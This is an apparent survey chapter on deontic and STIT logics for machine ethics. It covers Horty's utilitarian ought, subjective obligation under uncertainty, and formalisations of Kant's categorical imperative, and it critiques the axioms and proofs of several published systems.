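Utilitarianism judges an act by its results, so it can ignore the intentions and character traits that matter to double effect and virtue ethics. But it must compare the act with the others the agent could have chosen. Belnap, Perloff and Xu designed STIT logic to represent such alternatives, and DEAL took its operator "sees to it that" from STIT. In 2001 the philosopher John Horty added an operator to STIT for what an agent ought to do, based on the values of the possible outcomes.

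### Choices as sets of futures

STIT logic represents time as a tree. Each moment has one past and many possible futures, and a history is one complete path through the tree. A sentence about tomorrow can be true on one history and false on another, so the logic evaluates each sentence relative to both a moment and a history.

An agent's choices at a moment partition the histories that pass through it into groups, with each history in exactly one group. Each group is one available action. By acting, the agent confines the future to one group, but chance and other agents determine which history in that group comes about. "Agent a sees to it that p", written [a]p, is true if p holds on every history in the group that a chooses. If p holds on every history through the moment, p is settled, written □p.

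The choices must satisfy two conditions. First, an agent cannot choose now between histories that divide only later. Second, every combination of different agents' choices must be possible, so no agent's choice can remove an option that another agent has at the same moment.

On this definition, everyone sees to it that two and two make four, because that is settled. In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues mention a "deliberative" variant that excludes such cases by requiring that the result not be settled.

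### Horty's ought

Horty assigns each history a numerical value, which is the same for all agents. Suppose a patient has slid halfway out of bed. Robot a can lift her at once, fetch a hoist, or leave her for the day staff. Robot b can come to help or stay away.

| | b helps | b stays away |
|---|---|---|
| a lifts her | 10 | 0 |
| a fetches a hoist | 8 | 5 |
| a leaves her | 6 | 3 |

One choice dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. Fetching the hoist dominates leaving the patient, since 8 is more than 6 and 5 is more than 3. Lifting is the best choice if b helps and the worst if b stays away, so it neither dominates the others nor is dominated by them. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it. When the number of choices is finite, agent a ought to see to it that p, written ⊙[a]p, if p holds on every history in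 every optimal choice. Robot a therefore ought to see to it that it does not leave her, but has no obligation to lift her or to fetch the hoist in particular. Robot b ought to help, because the first column is better in every row.

The comparison has to go column by column. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) begins with a simpler version that compares every history in one choice with every history in the other. On that version, fetching the hoist would not dominate leaving the patient, because fetching it without help (5) is worse than leaving her with help (6).

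The table also shows why "it ought to be that a lifts the patient" differs from "a ought to lift the patient". In the best outcome, worth 10, a lifts the patient, so by the standard of ideal worlds it ought to be that a lifts her. But a cannot bring about that outcome alone, and lifting her without help leads to the worst one. It makes no difference that b ought to help, because Horty's definition does not assume that other agents do their duty. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, stress that a logic for regulating robots needs to represent what an agent ought to do, not only what ought to be the case.

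Dominance cannot account for every duty, though. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, describe two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other. They avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right, and British law requires them to keep left. Dominance would make this Jade's duty only if keeping left were at least as good as keeping right even when Kai keeps right, so a collision would have to be at least as good as passing safely. Lyon and van Berkel avoid this by dropping values and stipulating which choices are obligatory. The same formulas remain theorems, but whoever builds the model must already know which choices are best.

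### The hospital example in Athena

In 2004 Murakami published a complete set of axioms for Horty's logic and showed that it is decidable, so a program can in principle determine whether any given formula is a theorem. A year later Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded a proof system for it in Athena, a theorem-proving system that lets a person guide the reasoning.

Their 2006 paper explains the approach with two robots in an intensive care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, whose organs could save five other people. Robot R2 looks after a patient who needs very expensive pain medication. The hospital can adopt one of four ethical codes:

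- J: R1 ought to end its patient's life support.
- J*: J holds, and R2 ought to delay the medication.
- O: R2 ought not to delay the medication.
- O*: O holds, and R1 ought not to end life support.

Further premises label the four possible outcomes from worst to best. In the best, R1 maintains life support and R2 delivers the medication on time. The prover then checks whether each code implies this outcome, and only O* does.

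The proof needs one more premise, that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations, meaning those they are obligated to have. In Horty's logic every obligation is stringent, because an agent's obligations at a moment are settled at that moment, and whatever is settled is also obligatory. The premise therefore amounts to assuming that the robots always do what they ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues compare this assumption to a well-known theorem of modal logic, but it cannot be a theorem of Horty's logic, since agents there can break their obligations. With this premise, the result follows in a few steps of propositional logic.

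The hospital example also does not use dominance. The obligations come from the codes, and the outcome labels are symbols that the prover never compares. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that deontic logics suit ethical systems based on laws but not those that judge acts by their consequences. Horty's definition is a counterexample, but the hospital example fits their description.

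Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not provide for broken duties, and illustrate the problem with a version of Chisholm's story about a surgeon. Horty's logic does not solve the problem, because his ought obeys counterparts of K, D and necessitation, which allow the contradiction in KD to be derived here too. But his logic can at least express a violation, because "Jade ought to keep left, she can keep left, and she sees to it that she does not" is consistent.

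Lyon and van Berkel supply three things that they found missing from the Athena work: a guarantee that the proof search ends, automatic construction of explicit proofs, and an explanation when the search fails. Given any formula, their algorithm produces either a proof or a counter-model, which is a small model where the formula is false. The difficult part was making sure that the search stops. The rule that lets agents choose independently can keep adding new worlds forever, so the algorithm detects such loops.

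Counter-models would help with verdicts that rest on the absence of a proof, such as the double-effect reasoner's finding that an agent has no bad intentions. A counter-model would show how all the premises could be true and the accusation false. However, even without obligations, deciding formulas about several agents takes exponential time in the worst cases, and Lyon and van Berkel accept that such methods may be too slow for real-time decisions.

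### The hidden coin

Horty's ought depends on how things are, not on what the agent knows. He illustrated the problem this causes with three coin puzzles. Someone places a coin on a table, heads or tails up, and hides it from the agent, who can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. Only the payoff for refraining differs between the puzzles.

| Puzzle | Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet | What the agent ought to do, by Horty's 2001 definition | What it subjectively ought to do |
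|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | €0 | €5 | Bet | No obligation either way |
| 2 | €10 | €0 | €10 | No obligation either way | Refrain |
| 3 | €10 | €0 | €0 | Win | Bet, but not win |

In the first puzzle, betting on heads dominates the other choices if the coin is heads up, and betting on tails does if it is tails up. Either way the agent ought to bet, so it knows that it ought to, although it could lose a guaranteed €5 by betting. In the second, the agent plainly should refrain, because refraining gets it €10 without any risk, but it has no utilitarian obligation to refrain, because the right bet is equally good. In the third, it knows that it ought to win but cannot knowingly do so.

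Horty's own solution adds action types, so that "betting on heads" is the same type of action whichever way the coin lies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that in Horty's models an agent can never know which action it is performing, and they see no way to express one of the conditions on action types without infinitely many axioms. *Doing Without Action Types* also responds to the claim that STIT logic needs action types.

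Ramírez Abarca and Broersen instead distinguish an objective obligation, which is Horty's original ought, from a subjective one, written ⊙ₛ. For the subjective obligation, one choice dominates another only if it does so across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart, which here means comparing the choices for both heads and tails. Refraining in the second puzzle pays €10 in both cases, while each bet pays €10 in one and nothing in the other, so the agent subjectively ought to refrain. In the first puzzle, no choice dominates another.

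The table differs from their paper on the third puzzle. They list all three choices as subjectively optimal, but by their definition each bet dominates refraining, because it is better if the agent guesses right and no worse if it guesses wrong. The agent therefore subjectively ought to bet, which seems correct, since it has nothing to lose by betting. This does not affect their main conclusion that the agent has no subjective obligation to win.

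Three of their axioms describe how subjective obligation relates to knowledge:

- ⊙ₛ[a]p → ◇Kₐp. If a subjectively ought to see to it that p, then a can knowingly do so. (◇ means "it is possible that".)
- ⊙ₛ[a]p → Kₐ□⊙ₛ[a]p. If a has a subjective obligation, a knows that it is settled that it has it.
- Kₐp → [a]p. Agents know only what their own choice guarantees.

The first axiom excuses a doctor who does not know how to stop a patient's bleeding. Under the second, agents always know their subjective duties, so the logic cannot describe a robot that overlooks one. Under the third, an agent can know only what its own choice guarantees, so if b is free to help or stay away, a cannot know that b is helping. In the example with the patient, a could never know that it was safe to lift her, even if b were already reaching for her other arm.

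Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove that their axioms are sound (every theorem is true in all the models) and complete (every formula true in all the models is a theorem). Their completeness proof allows models with two value functions, one for objective and one for subjective obligation. They concede that using two functions has no philosophical motivation. With a single value function, they prove completeness only for the part of the language without objective obligation.

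### When dominance is not enough

In the first coin puzzle, the agent would have no obligation to refrain even if refraining paid €9.99. Dominance takes no account of how much an agent stands to gain or lose, or how likely each outcome is. This matters in a standard example from philosophy, in which ten miners are trapped in shaft A or shaft B and nobody knows which. Rescuers can block one shaft against a flood. Blocking the right one saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine.

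Most people would say that the rescuers should block neither shaft. Subjective dominance doesn't yield this obligation, because each option is worse than some other in at least one case. The objective ought is the wrong guide, since it requires them to block whichever shaft the miners are in. *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* (Spencer 2021) describes this as a case in which someone subjectively ought to do what they know is objectively wrong.

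Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, handles the miners case with Deontic Action Model Logic (DAML), which ranks actions by expected value. Its main operator is Oᵢ(U, α | φ), where U is the set of actions open to agent i. The formula is true if φ holds after action α and no other action in U has a higher expected deontic value. This value is the unweighted average desirability of the worlds that i considers possible after the action. If desirability is the number of lives saved, blocking either shaft has an expected value of (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and blocking neither has a value of 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither. Although the operator has two places, it is not a dyadic obligation of the kind needed for Chisholm's sentences, because φ does not affect how the actions are ranked.

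Cignarale argues that DAML is sound and complete by giving axioms for rewriting any formula containing O as one without it, in a logic already known to be complete. Two of the printed axioms need correcting. One makes "i ought to do α given not-φ" equivalent to "i can do α, and it is not true that i ought to do α given φ". If φ is a contradiction, the second half is always true, so i ought to do every action it can do, including blocking shaft A. Requiring α to have the highest expected value would fix this. The other axiom, for knowledge, wrongly requires the agent to know already that the action's preconditions hold.

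In a second example, Alice, a hospital worker, has to choose a drug for a patient and does not know that he is allergic to one of them. Drug 1 cures almost everybody but does nothing for people with the allergy. Drug 2 cures 40% of patients either way. For Alice, drug 1 has an expected value of 50 and drug 2 has 40, so she ought to give drug 1. Her colleague Bethany knows about the allergy. If she tells Alice, the expected value of drug 1 drops to 0 and Alice ought to give drug 2. DAML can put Alice's obligation inside Bethany's, so that Bethany ought to inform Alice and thereby make it the case that Alice ought to give drug 2.

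But the calculation ranks informing Alice and staying silent equally. Whether or not Bethany speaks, she considers the same two worlds possible, one for each drug, with an average value of 20. In DAML every action tied for best is obligatory, so Bethany ought to inform Alice and also ought to stay silent. To get the intended result, the model would have to let Bethany predict that Alice will do what she ought to do. Horty's definition handles ties better, since it would oblige Bethany only to do one or the other.

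Counting all worlds equally is also a poor substitute for probability. If the modeller divides the allergy into mild and severe forms, Alice considers three worlds possible instead of two. The expected value of drug 1 then falls to 33, and she ought to give drug 2, although she has learned nothing. Cignarale leaves adding probabilities to future work. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) had already added them to STIT logic, with beliefs based on probabilities and obligations based on expected utility. Another approach is to weigh norms instead of outcomes, relative to what the agent believes.

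The Rensselaer group mostly uses levels of likelihood instead of numerical probabilities. In *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues (2024) present an inductive version of DCEC and a program, ShadowAdjudicator, that weighs competing arguments and can change its conclusions over time. They point out that people rarely use probabilities and often get them wrong when they do, and they want machines to give arguments people can follow.

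Likelihood levels seem less suitable for deciding what to do than for deciding what to believe when two witnesses disagree, where they may be enough. If we know only that the miners are as likely to be in one shaft as the other, we can't tell whether saving nine lives for certain is better than an even chance of saving ten. To decide that, we need to combine likelihoods with values, usually by calculating expected value. Even Bringsjord and colleagues use probability as well as likelihood for one of their examples, the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors.

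### Intentions, times and quantifiers

The core requirements for modelling a utilitarian agent therefore include a way to represent uncertainty, because without one the agent has no guidance in a case as simple as the miners puzzle.

These logics partly meet R1. They combine obligation, action, knowledge and sometimes belief, but the versions discussed here have no operator for intention. Utilitarianism does not need one, but the doctrine of double effect does. The "sees to it that" operator cannot replace it. If civilians die on every history in which a pilot bombs a factory, the pilot sees to it that they die, whether their deaths are a means or a side effect.

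The models include times, but the operators have no time indices. A formula is true at a moment, so STIT logic can represent an obligation that exists now and disappears later. But the languages of Horty, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen cannot express what an agent believes now about what it ought to have done yesterday, which R2 would allow. Baniasadi and colleagues describe a version with operators for "always in the future" and "always in the past", while Lyon and van Berkel restrict theirs to a single moment. None of these logics has the special symbol for beliefs about oneself that R3 requires.

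None has quantifiers either, although according to the 2019 paper, comparing actions requires them. Horty's logic compares actions without them because the comparison is part of the definition of ⊙. The disadvantage is that utilitarianism is then part of the meaning of "ought" and not an axiom that a machine could examine or replace. General rules are also difficult to state without quantifiers. Bringsjord and colleagues note that even Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids robots to harm people, needs "for all robots", "for all humans" and "for all states of affairs". The last goes beyond R4 because it quantifies over what sentences express and not only over individuals. However, adding full quantifiers would remove the guarantee that Lyon and van Berkel's search always ends with a proof or a counter-model.

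## Kant's universal law

Utilitarian logics can leave out intentions because, in utilitarianism, whether an act is right depends on its results. In Immanuel Kant's ethics, it depends on the principle behind the act, called a maxim, which includes what the act is for. One such maxim is "I will make a false promise to repay a loan in order to get money". In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant gave several versions of one supreme moral rule, the categorical imperative. Under the first, the Formula of Universal Law, you may act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a law for everyone.

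The formula appeals to programmers because it doesn't mention any particular duty. Many systems start from a list of rules such as "do no harm", which someone has to write and then amend with exceptions. With Kant's formula, a machine might derive its duties from one axiom and ordinary facts. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways it might do so: by deduction, with a check for consistency; by commonsense reasoning, in which new facts can overturn old conclusions; or by something like revising beliefs to keep them coherent. Powers did not work out a formal system, but two later projects did, and both look for a contradiction.

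### Three readings of "contradiction"

An act passes Kant's test if you can will that everyone act the same way without contradicting yourself, whether or not you would like them to. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) distinguishes three readings of this contradiction. On the logical reading, the act becomes inconceivable when everyone does it. If everyone short of money made false promises, promises to repay would die out, so nobody could make one. On the teleological reading, the universal law conflicts with a natural purpose, such as the trust that promises serve to create. On the practical reading, the act stops achieving its aim, because nobody would lend money on the strength of a promise.

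All three readings rule out the false promise, but they give different results for violence. Suppose a mother kills a baby who cries at night so that she can sleep. Killing doesn't depend on any convention, so a world where every such mother does this is conceivable, and the logical reading doesn't rule it out. On the teleological reading, we can appeal to natural purposes, but the agent may not share them. Someone considering suicide, for example, need not care whether the instinct for self-preservation serves its purpose.

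The practical reading uses the agent's own purpose instead. Korsgaard's example is someone who is second in line for a job and thinks of murdering the rival. If everyone got jobs this way, the murderer would be the next victim, and wanting a job includes wanting to keep it. Korsgaard admits that this reading has trouble with killing for revenge, because the killer wants only the immediate result, which universal practice would not prevent. Kant scholars still disagree about which reading is right, but both formal systems use the practical one.

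It also accounts for Kant's distinction between strict and wide duties. If universal practice of a maxim defeats the maxim's own purpose, there is a contradiction in conception, and the duty is strict, such as the duty not to make false promises. If it defeats a purpose that every will must have, such as being able to pursue its ends, there is a contradiction in the will, and the duty is wide. Wide duties, such as helping others or developing one's talents, leave some choice about when and how much to do.

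### Obligations that carry a purpose

The practical reading cannot test a maxim that states no purpose. A logic for Kant must therefore be able to express that an act is forbidden when done for a certain purpose. For example, cutting someone with a knife might be murder if the purpose is to take her job, but surgery if she consents and the purpose is to save her life.

The obligation operators of DCEC, DDL and STIT logic do not represent the purpose for which an agent acts. In DCEC, one could try making an intention the condition of the obligation, so that an agent who intends to get money is obligated not to make a false promise. But someone who intends to get money might make a false promise for a different reason, such as getting a threatening visitor to leave. The condition would therefore also cover agents who have the purpose but do not act for it. Similarly, the definition of akrasia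 could express acting "because of" a desire only by comparing proofs.

### Singh's system

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added the Formula of Universal Law to DDL as an axiom, using the theorem prover Isabelle. The addition took about 100 lines of code. A maxim is a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal, as in "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". The main definitions are these:

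- Willing: agent s wills the maxim if s does A at every world where C holds.
- Effectiveness: the maxim is effective for s if, at every world, G holds exactly when s wills the maxim.
- Universalisability: the maxim is not universalisable if it is not effective when everyone wills it.
- The axiom: a well-formed maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited.

The second definition is rather strict. Running is not an effective way to get fit, for example, if one would get fit anyway.

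Singh discovered with the system that the axiom is inconsistent unless it is restricted to "well-formed" maxims. The restriction excludes maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Singh had not found it in the literature on Kant, and argues that it makes philosophical sense because a maxim of this kind cannot guide anybody's action.

Singh applied the system to two old problems. One is whether a ban on lying also bans jokes. A lie succeeds only if someone believes it, while a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. The program proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible, given the premise that nobody believes a statement once everyone utters it falsely.

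The other problem is the murderer who comes to your door looking for a victim hidden in your house. Korsgaard argues that you may lie to him. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* explains that her argument assumes he thinks you don't know his plan, so he is trying to deceive you. The lie would still work if everyone in your position told it, because he doesn't realise that you are in that position. Singh's program proves that this lie is permissible.

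But the definition of "well-formed" undermines these results. It requires that, at every world, both "if C then G" and "if C then s does A" be false. An ordinary conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A maxim is therefore well-formed only if, at every world, the circumstances hold, the agent does not do the act, and the goal is not achieved. A one-world model that Singh prints has this form. Since the agent never does the act, there is no world where everyone wills the maxim, so the maxim counts as not universalisable by default. The axiom then prohibits every well-formed maxim, whether it concerns lying or helping a neighbour.

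The printed proofs fit this diagnosis. The proof about lying uses only the assumptions that the maxim has three parts, that it is well-formed and that the circumstances hold, and never uses the definition of a lie or the premise about trust. The proof about joking makes the same three assumptions, so the same steps would also prohibit joking. Unless an act can be both prohibited and permissible, the assumptions of that proof must contradict one another. The proof about the murderer relies only on his maxim being well-formed and his being at the door. Neither assumption concerns what you may tell him, so a hidden contradiction is again the most likely explanation. Singh reports that this proof doesn't use the commonsense premises, but says this is because they are too weak to prohibit the lie.

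The definition presumably should have required only that the circumstances guarantee neither the act nor the goal, so that C holds without A at some world and C holds without G at some world. This change would require redoing the proofs.

Singh also compared the system with two others on eight tests. Plain DDL passes none. A formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976 passes two, because it is stronger than DDL and its obligations apply to everyone alike. Singh's system passes all eight, including tests for prohibiting conventional acts such as false promising and natural acts such as murder. But none of the tests checks that the system permits some harmless maxim, so they could not reveal that it prohibits too much. The system also inherits DDL's trouble with broken duties.

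### Olson's logic

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a quantified modal logic called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), which has an operator for acting for a purpose. For(φ₁, φ₂) means that an agent does φ₁ in order to achieve φ₂, where φ₁ says that the agent does or omits some action. Wills(a, φ) means that agent a wills that φ be true. Causes(φ₁, φ₂) means that doing or omitting an action brings φ₂ about. The deontic operators Perm, Imp and Obl, for "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory", apply only to maxims, so every moral verdict in FULL concerns an act and its purpose together. Six rules give the other operators their meaning:

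| Rule | From this | One may infer this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Causes(φ₁, φ₂) | φ₁ → φ₂ |
| 2 | Wills(a, φ) | ¬Wills(a, ¬φ) |
| 3 | φ → ψ | Wills(a, φ) → Wills(a, ψ) |
| 4 | Wills(a, φ) | Alive(a), and anything else that willing requires |
| 5 | For(φ₁, φ₂) | φ₁, and that the agent wills φ₂ |
| 6 | For(φ₁, φ₂) | Causes(φ₁, φ₂) |

In Olson's main example, Karli plans to make a false promise to Jan in order to have money to travel. To turn her maxim M into a universal law, the logic replaces names with variables. The agent and anyone named in the purpose get "for all", while anyone named only in the act gets "for some". The result, UL(M), is

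∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))),

or "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone". A maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from the background facts together with the assumption that the agent wills both M and UL(M). Olson supplies three facts:

- B1: Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2: Promising to repay causes someone to have travel money only if the person they promise believes it.
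- B3: Anyone believes such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise. (Assumed)
2. Karli wills that someone makes a false promise. (1, B1, rule 3)
3. Karli wills that nobody believes promises to repay. (2, B3, rule 3)
4. Karli wills that promising to repay never causes anyone to have travel money. (3, B2, rule 3)
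5. Karli wills that her false promise to Jan does not cause her to have travel money. (4, since a false promise is a kind of promise)
6. Karli does not will that her false promise causes her to have travel money. (5, rule 2)
7. Karli wills her maxim. (Assumed)
8. Karli wills that her false promise causes her to have travel money. (7, rules 6 and 3)
9. Contradiction. (6 and 8)

This follows Korsgaard's reasoning closely. Karli wills that her promise work and also wills a world where it can't.

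### The premises behind the verdicts

However, the proof does not need the universal law. By rule 5, Karli's maxim already implies that she makes a false promise. By B3 nobody then believes promises, so by B2 no promise gets anyone the money, but by rule 6 hers does. Line 7 is therefore enough for a contradiction, and one could delete lines 1 and 2. The problem is B3, because it makes a single false promise anywhere destroy all trust. If that were true, false promises would never work, whereas on the practical reading they are wrong because they work only as long as other people are honest.

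A realistic premise would be that if most promises to repay are false, few people believe them. One false promise would then do no harm, and deriving the contradiction would require both the universal law and a premise that many people want travel money. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that "for all" and "for some" cannot express this, and plans to add quantifiers for "most" and "few".

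Olson gives two more proofs, about murdering a rival for a job and about never helping anyone in order to have time for leisure. Both do need the universal law, but they also depend on facts that could easily have been otherwise:

| Maxim | Background facts | What would block the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Murder the other candidate to get the job and keep it | This works only if nobody murders you; someone else wills to be hired over Karli and keep the job | Nobody else wants the job |
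| Never help anyone, to have leisure | Everyone wills to have leisure; nobody stays alive without someone else's help | One helpful person has no wish for leisure |

Olson defends the assumption about a competitor on the grounds that Karli can never be certain there isn't one. But the premise states that there is one, and FULL has no operator for what Karli knows or considers possible. The result for revenge, a case Korsgaard found hard, is even stranger. Under the universal law, anyone who wants Karli dead kills her. Willing requires being alive, so she cannot will this if someone wants her dead. The argument in FULL that she must not kill for revenge therefore works only if she has such an enemy.

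### Willing every truth

Rule 3 has the same flaw as the printed DCEC rule under which an agent with any belief would believe every truth. Rule 3 applies to any conditional that happens to be true, so if Karli wills anything, Karli wills every truth the program can prove, even an unrelated one such as the price of bread. Many modal logics have a similar rule but restrict it to conditionals that are theorems. FULL's proofs need the stronger version because B1 to B3 are facts about the world, not theorems.

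If an agent wills every truth, rule 2 prevents it from willing anything that the facts rule out. This is a problem because a maxim's universal law is nearly always false in the actual world. Olson says that a surgeon may cut into a willing patient to save her life. The universal law of that maxim is that everyone who wills that someone live cuts into that person. Suppose it is a background fact that the patient's husband wills that she live and does not cut into her. The surgeon then cannot will the universal law without contradiction, and the operation becomes impermissible.

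We could limit rule 3 to theorems and specify which facts carry over into the imagined world. Facts about how trust works should carry over, but not facts about who is currently making promises. Choosing these facts is the same problem as choosing which facts to keep when evaluating a counterfactual, which also caused trouble for double effect. Kant's test depends on what would happen if everyone acted on the maxim, so it seems to need a counterfactual operator, which FULL lacks.

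The lack of time indices causes other unwanted results. By rules 1, 5 and 6, anyone who acts for a purpose achieves it. Suppose Karli has no travel money and plans to work extra shifts to get some. Her maxim implies that she has the money, which contradicts the facts, so even honest work is impermissible. If a soldier throws herself on a grenade to save others, her maxim implies both that she is alive, because she wills something, and that she is dead, because of the grenade. FULL therefore forbids all self-sacrifice that ends in death, even without the universal law. With time indices, the soldier could be alive when she wills the act and dead afterwards.

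### Permission as the absence of a contradiction

A maxim is permissible when no contradiction follows from it, so a machine with very few facts may do almost anything. For example, the false promise passes the test without B2 and B3. *Deontological Machine Ethics* raises a related worry, that a consistency test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. Adding facts can remove a permission but never restore one, because a contradiction that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. The surgeon, for instance, could not regain her permission by learning that the patient has consented.

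A program can show that a maxim is impermissible by finding a contradiction, but searching for an hour without finding one does not show that the maxim is permissible. Because FULL has full quantifiers, no program can decide in every case whether a maxim is permissible. Olson adds a default that a maxim is impermissible unless one can prove it permissible. With this default, a program that treated an unfinished search as a failed proof would forbid harmless acts because they were hard to check.

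The definition of obligation also produces conflicting obligations. In FULL, doing φ₁ for φ₂ is obligatory if omitting φ₁ for φ₂ is impermissible. Suppose neither whistling nor refraining from whistling causes Karli to get a job. By rule 6, it is then impermissible for her to do either in order to get a job. She is therefore obligated both to whistle and to refrain from whistling in order to get a job.

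### The duty to help others

Olson derives Karli's duty to help somebody from the ban on never helping anyone for the sake of leisure. The exact duty is to help somebody in order to have leisure, because the definition of obligation copies the purpose from the forbidden maxim. Kant instead thought that we should further other people's ends as far as we can, so the purpose of helping Jan should be something that Jan needs. If it is also a fact that helping people does not produce leisure, helping for leisure is both obligatory and impermissible.

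Olson defines the two kinds of contradiction to separate wide duties, such as Kant's duty to help, from strict ones. A contradiction in conception occurs when one can prove that the agent wills both that the act causes its purpose and that it does not. A contradiction in the will occurs when one can prove that the agent wills both a fact that willing requires, such as being alive, and its opposite.

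But FULL includes first-order logic, in which everything follows from a contradiction. If one of these conflicts is provable, so is the other, and every forbidden maxim falls under both definitions. Keeping the two kinds apart would require looking at how a proof reaches its contradiction, not only at what is provable. FULL also cannot express that Karli should help sometimes and to some extent, because a single act of help would permanently satisfy the formula.

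### How to describe a maxim

Before a program can test a maxim, someone has to decide what the maxim is. Singh includes the agent's circumstances, which invites what Kantians call the tailoring objection. A man called John Doe could adopt the maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie for easy money." This maxim passes the test, because very few people would be lying if everyone with that name followed it. Olson excludes circumstances to avoid this problem, but they often matter. The surgeon's universal law sounds absurd mainly because it omits the facts that she is a surgeon and that the patient needs an operation.

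The wording of the purpose can also change the verdict. Karli's purpose in the murder example is to be hired over Jan and keep the job. If we describe it only as holding the job securely, Jan's name appears only in the act. The universal law becomes "everyone who wills to hold a job securely murders someone", which no longer implies that anyone murders Karli. The contradiction disappears, and the murder is permissible unless the facts produce another contradiction. Olson concedes that a true but unhelpful description, such as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", could make the test permit a murder, and that choosing a proper description probably still takes moral judgment.

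Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, offer a partial remedy. They treat every action as a plan C ⇒ A, where C lists the conditions that the agent takes as sufficient reason for doing A. Their test, written for an agent a, is

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))).

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". The agent must therefore be able to rationally believe that it could still have its reasons and perform the act if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. A shoplifter's reasons are that he wants a watch and can get away with stealing one. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, the shop would lock the watches up, so he cannot rationally believe that he would still get away with it.

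To prevent tailoring, Hooker and Kim require a plan to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's real reasons. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren to get to a meeting with the boss on time. If the driver would do the same to pick up the children, the real reason is that being on time is important, and the plan fails the test. John Doe's plan would likewise have to leave out his name, since he would presumably lie under any other name. But an eccentric who would lie only because of his name would still pass. Hooker and Kim also leave it to human beings to find out what the agent's real reasons are.

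They add a second principle, that a plan must not interfere with other people's plans. If you intend to cross the road when no car is coming, someone who pulls you back from an empty road interferes with your plan, but someone who pulls you out of the path of a car does not, because your plan never included crossing in front of one. The principle makes good use of a purpose-like structure, but it protects only plans that people have actually formed.

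### The Formula of Humanity

The Formula of Humanity, another version of Kant's imperative, does not involve imagined worlds. It forbids treating anyone, including yourself, merely as a means and not also as an end. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) expresses it in causal models. A model lists the possible acts and their consequences, equations specifying what causes what, the goals of each act, and whom each act or consequence affects for better or worse. One event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first.

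You treat people as ends if some goal of your act benefits them and none harms them. Treating people as means has two readings. On the first, you do so if your act, or something it causes, affects them and also brings about a goal. On the second, affecting them is enough. An act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. Diverting a trolley from five people onto one is permissible on the first reading, because the one person's death does not help save the five, but impermissible on the second.

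The principle can forbid acts that harm nobody. If Bob gives Alice flowers only so that Celia will be happy to see Alice happy, he treats Alice merely as a means. If he also makes Alice's happiness a goal, the same gift is permissible. The principle also permits some harmful means, such as amputating one's own leg to survive, which Lindner and Bentzen say the doctrine of double effect would strictly forbid. A false promise fails on both readings because the lender's loss is part of the goal.

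Lindner and Bentzen's rule permits letting someone drown, because a bystander who walks on doesn't use the person as a means. They therefore add that, among permissible acts, one should choose the act whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory way to capture the duty to develop one's talents. Their software, part of the HERA library, checks each case against a model instead of searching for a proof, so it needs no background theory of trust or survival. But the programmer has to put the moral judgment into the model. In their version of Bob's suicide, the act is impermissible because death cannot benefit him. A programmer who listed death as a benefit to someone in unbearable pain would get the opposite verdict.

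### What Kant adds to the list

All four systems represent purposes, the main requirement of Kant's theory that is missing from the 2019 list. R1 requires operators for intention and obligation, but not a way to apply an obligation to an act done for a purpose.

| System | R1, several kinds of operator | R2, times | R3, beliefs about oneself | R4, quantifiers | Purpose | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
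| Singh | Partly | No | No | Yes | Part of the maxim | No |
| Olson | Partly; no belief or knowledge | No | No | Yes, but not "most" or "few" | An operator | An operator |
| Hooker and Kim | Partly; rational belief and possibility | No | No | Yes | Among the reasons | No |
| Lindner and Bentzen | No | No | No | No | A list of goals for each act | Equations |

The 2019 list includes causation only as something the reasoner should compute. In FULL, Karli wills that her promise cause her to have the money, so causation has to appear inside another operator in a formula. Rule 1 is FULL's only rule for drawing conclusions from a causal claim. FULL has no rule for deriving a causal claim from more basic facts, and an event calculus would help with that. R4 is also too weak, because conventions such as promising depend on what most people do.

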